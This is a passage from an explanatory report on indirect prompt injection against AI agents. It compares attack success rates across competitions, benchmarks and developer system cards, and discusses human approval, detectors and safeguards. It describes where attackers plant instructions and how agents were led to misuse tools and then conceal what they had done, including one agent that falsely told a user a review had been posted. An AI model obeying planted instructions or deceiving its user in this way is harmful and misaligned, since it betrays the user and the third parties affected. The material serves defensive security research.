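The hardest tasks for all these designs are those in which the user wants outside text to determine the plan. A user might ask an agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requests, or to keep querying a database until the results answer a question. The planner has to read the email to list the steps, which exposes it to injection again. A plan can cover some of these tasks by anticipating the likely cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

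### Can a person approve the difficult cases?

Most of these designs fall back on asking the user. Meta's rule requires supervision for an agent with all three properties, and CaMeL can ask about an unfamiliar recipient. A vigilant user would catch many attacks, but users don't stay vigilant, and some requests are hard to judge. Few people can tell whether an unfamiliar shell command is safe, and nobody can see a hidden character in a draft email.

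Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But 62% of users had at some point either turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose in this artificial environment than on their own projects, so people may do better in real work. Still, the decline is consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention.

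Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The check did much better than the testers, but it is still a detector. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison doubts that any such check could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine part of running tests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

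Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission to use the sending tool once. Planted text can then make the agent use that permission to send private data instead of the reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, the injection can't make the agent send anything else, although an attacker who can time the reply may still learn something from it.

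Asking users for approval less often may help as well. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. CaMeL and similar designs produce a complete plan before the agent acts, so a user could review it once instead of approving every step. That review would confirm that the plan is to email Bob, but the user would still have to check the address that the quarantined model fills in later.

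## How often are agents hijacked in independent tests?

No design described so far stops every attack, so anyone deploying an agent needs to know roughly how many succeed. Independent testers have published attack success rates from 0.5% to 81%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, and the same model can look safe in one test and highly vulnerable in another.

### NIST's early evaluation

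In January 2025, CAISI, part of NIST, published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted the attacks in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. The team developed them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others, so the attacks couldn't exploit quirks of the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

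Both measurements used the same agent. The team wrote the new attacks for office tasks, but the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about where an agent works.

Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed, which accounts for the rise from 57% to 80% mentioned earlier. But those averages cover five malicious tasks that differ widely in harm. The agent often downloaded and ran an attacker's program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. It was much less likely to complete a long ransom attack, which required emailing out the user's largest files and deleting the originals. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

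### The spring 2025 competition

Two months later, far more people attacked a wider range of models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for their developers, ran a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and competed for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested.

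Many of these attacks were direct, so they don't count as hijacking. In one scenario, a participant posing as a patient tried to get a medical clerk's agent to reveal someone else's records. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. One possible reason is that developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users, and much less time training them to distrust documents.

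The 27.1% success rate for indirect attacks is hard to interpret as the odds of a single attempt succeeding. The paper gives a combined rate of 12.7% for direct and indirect attacks, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%, so the two figures must have different bases. The 3.4% fits better with the range of 1.47% to 6.49% that Gray Swan published for individual models. The paper's comparison of direct and indirect attacks is decent evidence that indirect ones worked better, but it doesn't show that planted text worked more than a quarter of the time.

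After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One attack was enough to make a model misbehave in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models, and nearly all the models failed in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attacks. These attacks had all succeeded at least once before, so an attacker without a stock of proven attacks would need more attempts.

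### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan then organised a competition on indirect attacks alone, which Dziemian and colleagues wrote up in March 2026. Over three weeks, about 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced the 8,648 successes mentioned earlier. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

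In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid what had happened in its final message. Ordinary code checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the attacker's target, and a language model scored the concealment from 0 to 10. In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A successful attack made it post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star one was online.

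This rule lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final message, so its official rate was 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and hid fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions. Concealment matters more for harm that the user can still reverse, such as a bad review, than for a leaked password, where the rate before concealment is the better guide. That rate was 1% to 3% for the most robust models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

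Rates also varied by setting.

| Setting | Attack success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents did better because the organisers built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. In the tool-use scenarios, by contrast, a language model simulated some of the tool outputs. If the suspicion is right, realistic tests would give lower rates for tool use as well. Some models also had weaknesses that the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer, and Opus 4.5's rate was also higher when it operated a computer (1.1%) than when it called tools (0.6%).

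### What a rate of 0.5% means

Although only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus 4.5, attackers broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. (The other four were part of a pilot.) They made about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard and had drawn the same number of attempts, the chance of at least one success in each would have been:

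1 − (1 − 0.005)^324 ≈ 80%

If the successful attacks had been spread evenly, attackers would have broken the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke it in 13, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios. This may be partly because participants chose where to spend their effort. Still, a company that wants to use such a model would learn more from knowing which 13 scenarios it failed in than from the average success rate.

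In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the competition's lead organiser argues that 0.5% is a serious risk because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The risk depends on how many of those inputs are attacks. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items a day, and one in 10,000 is an attack as effective as the average attempt in the competition. At a 0.5% success rate, attackers would hijack that agent about once every five and a half years, and a company running 2,000 such agents would have about one hijacking a day.

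Dziemian also points out that successes accumulated at a steady pace throughout the competition. This doesn't prove that people kept finding new weaknesses, because participants could reuse a working text with small changes, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries. Zorz gives the same warning about large collections of attacks in general.

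The competition was only partly independent. Anthropic proposed it, several developers helped design the scenarios, and Anthropic's models performed best. However, participants saw the models under random names, and similar numbers of people attacked most of them, so participants had little opportunity to favour any developer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, one of the government partners, also emphasises that the models differed sharply and that capability alone did not explain the differences.

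### Do attacks carry over to other models?

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers think that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness that many models share. A simpler explanation is that only a good attack gets past a well-defended model, and a good attack is likely to work on other models too. Participants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model to use on another, which would make attacks seem to carry over more than they otherwise would.

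Whichever explanation is right, an attacker who practises on a free open model can't expect the resulting attacks to work on the most robust models. The attacker would have to practise on the robust model itself, where its developer might notice. But one attack that succeeds there could also work on most other agents.

Luck also affected which attacks succeeded. During the competition, the organisers judged each attack only once per model. Many attacks that had broken a model failed when the organisers reran them on it, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

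### Later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios, because models quickly learn to resist published attacks. AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The largest round, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, followed in October. It offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until 2 November, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

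In the first Arena, the organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. In this round, participants attack production harnesses, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model in the public Arena has its guardrails on. The results should be closer to what an attacker would meet in practice, but they won't be directly comparable with the earlier rates.

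A lower attack success rate in a later round might not mean that models had improved. Fredrikson said that models have become substantially more robust since the first Arena in 2024, but also that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people can and will do it. Even if the models stay the same, success rates may fall if the best attackers leave, or rise if mainly beginners leave.

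Less formal tests have the same problem. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant all failed. By the usual rule of thumb, this makes an average success rate above 0.05% unlikely, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison considers the result real progress but still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

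### INFUSE: agents at the command line

Unlike a competition, whose results depend on who takes part, a benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a server. They wrote 56 attacks with goals like stealing passwords or installing a back door, and planted them in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. They made 26,220 runs without added defences, ranging from 94 for one model to 1,977 for another.

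Attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to code that looked for traces such as a stolen file or a changed password. The average gives each of the 19 models equal weight, including old or small ones like GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, so it is a poor guide to how often attacks would compromise the models a typical customer would use.

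Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking Sonnet 4.6's low rate as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. GPT-5, with a rate of 26.3%, often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the job and carried it out alongside the real work. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would rarely have noticed a problem.

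The judge was itself an old model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found that its verdicts agreed only moderately with people's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while a committee of three models scored 0.92. It also tended to miss compromised runs, so the true average in this test may be somewhat above 19.6%.

### Five defences compared

Nguyen and colleagues also compared five defences on five models, using 20 of the attacks and up to ten of the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks in this subset succeeded 58.2% of the time.

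| Defence | How it works | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | A detector built for chat screens the text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | A detector built for chat screens the text | 43.8% |
| Input transformation | The harness paraphrases outside text | 41.9% |
| Delimiter isolation | The harness marks where each piece of outside text came from | 25.7% |
| Instructional hardening | The prompt warns the model not to follow planted instructions | 14.3% |

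A plain warning in the prompt worked best, and the two specialised detectors worked worst. The detectors were designed for harmful conversations, so there was little for them to flag in a line of a configuration file. Paraphrasing made two of the models slightly easier to hijack, perhaps because it kept the instruction and changed only the wording.

The warning would probably work less well in practice than in this test, because the attacks were fixed and Nasr and colleagues found that defences of this sort fail once an attacker can adapt. Its effect on useful work also varied widely between models. Judged task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. A developer can add such a warning with almost no effort, but has to test it on the model they are using.

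The harness also made a large difference. In the main test, agents ran in a bare harness that let them do anything through a single command line. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and replayed them in two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. The Arena's reruns suggest that some would have failed on a second try even in the original harness, so the change of harness doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the 19.6% figure to finished products.

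### Shopping agents

The highest hijacking rates in a recent test come from online shopping. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in a working copy of a shop. Each agent ran on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attackers could only write reviews, set ratings and edit product details, as any customer or seller can.

Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 involved indirect attacks. The success rate ranged from 41.67% for NanoBrowser with GPT-5 to 68.59% for NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks aimed at the user, such as tampering with an order or extracting personal details, succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than a fifth. Other attacks harmed a rival seller, and the user might never learn of that harm or care about it.

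Attacks worked much better when their goal resembled the user's. Planted text promoting the kind of product the user wanted succeeded 71% of the time on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. For a product from another category, the rates dropped to 31% and 28%. In a small extra test, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the picture of one pack of Diet Pepsi and changed nothing else on the page. The agent chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. People fall for misleading packaging too, so some of these successes are closer to ordinary false advertising than to hijacking an agent.

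Agents sometimes avoided being hijacked because they failed to reach the planted text. In one set of purchase attacks, BrowserUse had to find the product before it could reach that text, and the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time. When the researchers started the agent at the planted text, the rate rose to 97.2%. They conclude that a more capable agent, which would get lost less often, would be hijacked at least as often as their figures show. That holds only if the more capable agent is no better at recognising an attack.

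### Can the rates be compared?

GPT-5 took part in three of these tests. It carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts in the Arena, 26.3% of runs in INFUSE, and 41.67% or 52.99% of runs in the shop, depending on the browser agent. Its developer didn't make it forty times weaker between tests. Several differences between the tests push the rates apart:

- **Number of attempts.** The Arena's rate counts every failed experiment by every participant, including beginners. INFUSE and the shopping study count only finished attacks that researchers had prepared.
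- **Choice of attacks.** When Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already worked on some model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate went from 8.5% to 45%. Counted by scenario, it was 100%.
- **Attacker's knowledge.** Arena participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess at both, while someone posting a fake review needs to know very little.
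- **Definition of success.** The Arena usually required concealment. The other tests counted a hijacking whether or not the user could see it, and each used a different judge.
- **Settings.** Most models in the Arena, GPT-5 among them, ran with their extended reasoning turned off. In a rerun with one model, Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

Rates within a single test are easier to compare because the judge and the pool of attacks stay the same, although some models in INFUSE faced far fewer of the attacks than others. But the ranking of models may change with the harness. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. A buyer therefore has to test the whole product to know how safe it is.

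Whether a figure is too high or too low also depends on the question it is used to answer. The table gives a judgement, based on each test's design, for two questions: how likely one planted text is to hijack a current agent, and how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed eventually.

| Test | Rate | As the odds for one planted text today | As the odds for a persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
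| CAISI, new attacks | 81% | Far too high, because the team tailored the attacks to a 2024 model | Too low for that model, since repetition adds successes |
| Spring 2025 competition, indirect attacks | 27.1% | Too high, because the models are old and the base is uncertain | Too low, since every model failed on every behaviour |
| Arena | 0.5–8.5% | Uncertain, because attackers knew a lot but many attempts were poor | Far too low, since even the best model failed in 13 scenarios |
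| INFUSE | 19.6% | Probably too high, because of older models and a bare harness | Too low, since each fixed attack had one try |
| Shopping agents | 42–69% | Probably too high, because both models date from 2025 | Too low, since the attacks never adapted |

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and newer models may do much better or fail in new ways. The rates in the table also apply only when someone has planted an attack where the agent will look. An agent that reads only a company's internal files might not encounter one for months.

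## Are the newest models harder to hijack?

Anthropic's newest models are much harder to hijack than the ones it released in late 2025, judging by tests the company has run or commissioned. It is hard to say exactly how much harder, because Anthropic replaces a test when its models do too well on it, and a model that scored 0% on one version has scored 79% on the next. The results appear in system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models, so the company selling the model has usually also chosen the test.

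### Attacks from Gray Swan's competitions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with results from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that Gray Swan built from competition attacks known to work on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the rate reached 92%.

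These figures almost certainly cover more than hijacking. Anthropic published two charts from the benchmark, one for indirect attacks alone and another that also included jailbreaks and direct injections. The chart in the launch announcement, which Willison describes, is broadly titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks". For indirect attacks alone, Anthropic later put Opus 4.5's rate at 16.5% after 100 attempts. Gray Swan had corrected some of the grading by then, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 63%. The 16.5% figure is the better guide to the danger from planted text.

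Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about as resistant on the same measure, at 14.8%. Its rate rose to 21.7% with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. Extended thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant. Anthropic could not find the cause, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private, and the pattern did not recur in Anthropic's other tests.

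Claude models eventually got close to a perfect score on ART, so Anthropic retired it. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), has 28 scenarios from a Gray Swan competition in early 2026. From the attacks that participants found, Anthropic selected 1,130 that worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

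| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three variants. One try against Sol was therefore more likely to work than 15 tries against Opus 5. But Opus 5 came out months after the competition, so it faced only static attacks, which competitors had no chance to adapt to it.

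### An automated attacker with 200 attempts

To test whether its models can be hijacked during coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and the insights of human experts. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding test. It succeeded at least once in 10% of the scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in 70% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models used extended thinking.

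Later models did not match Opus 4.6's score of zero. In July, again with extended thinking, Shade hijacked Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios and Opus 5 in 13 of 40. Either Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack than Opus 4.6, or Shade had improved. A July score for Opus 4.6 would have settled the question, but Anthropic's table doesn't include one.

In the computer-use test, where the agent works through the screen, Anthropic did retest an old model against a new attacker. In November 2025, the attacker, Shade, failed in every attempt against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic and Gray Swan then developed a stronger version of Shade, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of the scenarios. The November result was therefore due as much to the attacker's weakness as to the model's strength.

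Anthropic said it would use the stronger attacker from then on, so the results below probably come from the same test. All the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

| Model | Published | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 41.8% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
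| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 7.1% |

This is the best evidence of a real trend, but the test has only 14 scenarios. Shade broke seven of them against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5. With safeguards on, single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.7% of the time, and 57.1% of scenarios were broken at least once within 200 attempts.

### The browser tests

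Anthropic built a test for agents that browse the web. In February, the attacker had ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios. It hijacked Opus 4.5 in 18.8% of the scenarios and Opus 4.6 in 2.1%. Both models ran with extended thinking and without safeguards.

By July, Anthropic was using 129 different scenarios with attacks by professional red teamers. It chose scenarios in which the attack always reaches the model, and the attacker again had ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran the models in its agent product Claude Cowork, first without safeguards and then in auto mode, which screens both what the agent reads and what it tries to do.

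| Model, with extended thinking | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks in the browser succeeded about thirty times as often against Opus 4.8 in July as against Opus 4.6 in February, but probably only because the July attacks were much better. Within the July test, Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, and only one attack on Opus 4.8 in auto mode succeeded, or 0.08% of attempts.

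### Repeated attempts are not independent

Opus 4.5's results on ART make it possible to test the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, on a real model. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%

Gray Swan measured 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, so at least one of its assumptions must be false.

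One explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for a single attempt, 34% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, almost exactly as measured. Many other mixes of easier and harder targets would fit about as well, and attacks outside this collection might still work against the targets given no chance here.

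The attacks may also be similar to one another, so a model that resists one would tend to resist the next few. Averages can't separate this effect from differences between targets.

The same gap appears in the July results:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
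| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

Successful attacks were concentrated in the fewest scenarios in the computer-use test. About 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in only 11 of 129 scenarios, and about 43% of the attempts in those 11 worked.

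As with the Arena's results, a customer would learn more from knowing which scenarios were successfully attacked than from the average, but Anthropic's tables show only how many there were.

### What produced the gains

Training accounts for part of the gains. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied Opus 4.5, describes reinforcement learning in which the model is exposed to injections in simulated web content and rewarded for identifying them. The models themselves kept improving after that. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks broke 81 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 11 with Opus 5, and nothing but the model had changed.

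General capability doesn't explain the improvement well. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks in the browser far better than the more capable Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model released in October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks on computer use. A small model can apparently learn much of this resistance, though perhaps not equally for every kind of work.

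Detectors account for another part of the gains. Many of Anthropic's products run detectors it calls probes, which check the result of each tool call and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the coding test, the probes lowered the number of scenarios that Shade broke from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 and from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8. In computer use they made no clear difference. The number stayed at one for Opus 5 and went from seven to eight for Opus 4.8.

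Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. It had by far the largest effect in the browser, where it reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from about 400 to one and broken scenarios for Mythos 5 from 71 to none. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single successful attempt, which is too little to distinguish them. The zero successful attempts that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 are therefore mainly a result of the product's safeguards.

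Anthropic expects the two layers to fail independently, because one acts on incoming text and the other on outgoing actions. That is plausible, but the tables can't confirm it because they show only the layers' combined effect in the browser. Detectors can also share blind spots, as Yang's two judges did.

Safeguards are useful only if they don't stop too much legitimate work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in ordinary traffic fell to a fifteenth of their earlier rate. Attacks succeeded in three of the 389 scenarios with the new safeguards, compared with one under the old ones. That difference could be chance, but a detector that raises fewer alarms will often miss a few more attacks. Anthropic published how many attacks auto mode stopped in the July test, but not how many legitimate tasks it blocked.

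### What other developers publish

VentureBeat compared Anthropic's disclosures about Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's about GPT-5.2 and Google's about Gemini 3. It singled out Anthropic for breaking down attack success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. The rates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in coding to 78.6% in computer use with extended thinking, so a developer that published only one of those figures could make the same model look either fully secure or very easy to hijack.

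OpenAI has disclosed more about its methods, such as its automated attacker, than about success rates. The rates in its paper on the instruction hierarchy are for GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would perform.

The comparable figures for GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark come from the system card of a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped the other companies' models, which still did worse. But Anthropic selected the attacks, and a different selection might have produced smaller gaps. The chart also included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns against comparing it directly, because it was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks and some of them may have been tailored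 to it.

These scores also come from one benchmark of up to 15 attempts, so they don't show how GPT-5.6 or Muse Spark would hold up after 200 attempts by an attacker that adapts. The benchmark tests the models alone, so the scores also leave out any protection that OpenAI's and Meta's own products add, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode.

### Is the problem close to solved for some uses?

After Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the company might have overcome the biggest security flaw in AI agents, at least in its own software. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who put the success rate of attacks at "~0" when the model's training, the probes and auto mode work together.

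There is a good case for this view if the agent's use is narrow enough. Professional red teamers made 1,290 attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions it was certain to see, and none succeeded in auto mode. In ordinary use, many planted instructions never reach the model. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A ready-made attack is unlikely to work against someone who uses such a product to compare hotels or collect public information, and a rare success would do limited harm as long as the agent can't spend money or reach private files.

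The evidence is much weaker for an agent with access to valuable data. None of the 129 scenarios was broken, but by the usual rule of thumb, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Making ten attempts at each scenario doesn't lower that limit much, because success depends heavily on the scenario. An attacker who can try the same text on thousands of users with different tasks might find some who are vulnerable.

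The attackers may also have been less adaptive than the test's name implies. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive but describes scenarios that already contain strong attacks, so it isn't clear that anyone revised those attacks against Opus 5 in auto mode. In the coding test, Shade trained on earlier models, and Anthropic then used the result against the new ones. Anthropic described an attacker optimised directly against the test cases only for computer use, and that attacker still succeeded in one scenario with the probes on.

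Earlier system cards included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model for money. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when Anthropic published that model's card. This gap is significant because human attackers outdid the automated search in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, and because both ART and the first computer-use test looked nearly solved until someone made a harder test. Anthropic presented Opus 4.5's results to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved".

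A good score in one setting is also weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but without safeguards, attacks succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models in the browser, but Shade succeeded against it in four of 14 computer-use scenarios, compared with one for Opus 5.

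The zero applies only to one configuration of one company's product. Cowork always runs the probes, but a user can leave auto mode off, and Anthropic published no browser figure for the probes alone. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 may have neither safeguard. For that company, the 11 scenarios in which attacks succeeded without safeguards are a better starting point than the zero, though its own harness could make the result better or worse.

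### Since Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in the model's *System Card* (2026) is slightly more cautious. It says that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

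The weakness probably concerns pasted text. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns that the model may follow instructions inside text a user has pasted, and it recommends marking such text. If a user copies a stranger's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the email arrives in the user's own message rather than in a tool result, so the model lacks the clearest sign that someone else wrote it. An instruction hierarchy also ranks user messages above tool results.

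Tests that plant attacks in web pages and tool results don't measure whether a model follows malicious instructions in text the user pasted, so a model can improve on all of them while becoming easier to hijack this way. Probes that inspect only tool results would also miss these attacks. Marking the pasted text helps the model distinguish it from the user's own instructions, but the developer has to know which part of the message was pasted, and the model still has to avoid following instructions in the marked text.

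In the same safety tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also helped with more of the legitimate security work. This doesn't contradict the injection results, because refusing a malicious user and resisting a planted instruction are different skills. If an attacker does hijack the model, it may be more likely to carry out a harmful request, but Anthropic's summary gives no result for that case.

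Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Its system card has a section on prompt injection, so the Opus 5 figures are no longer Anthropic's latest.

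## How often are agents hijacked in real use?

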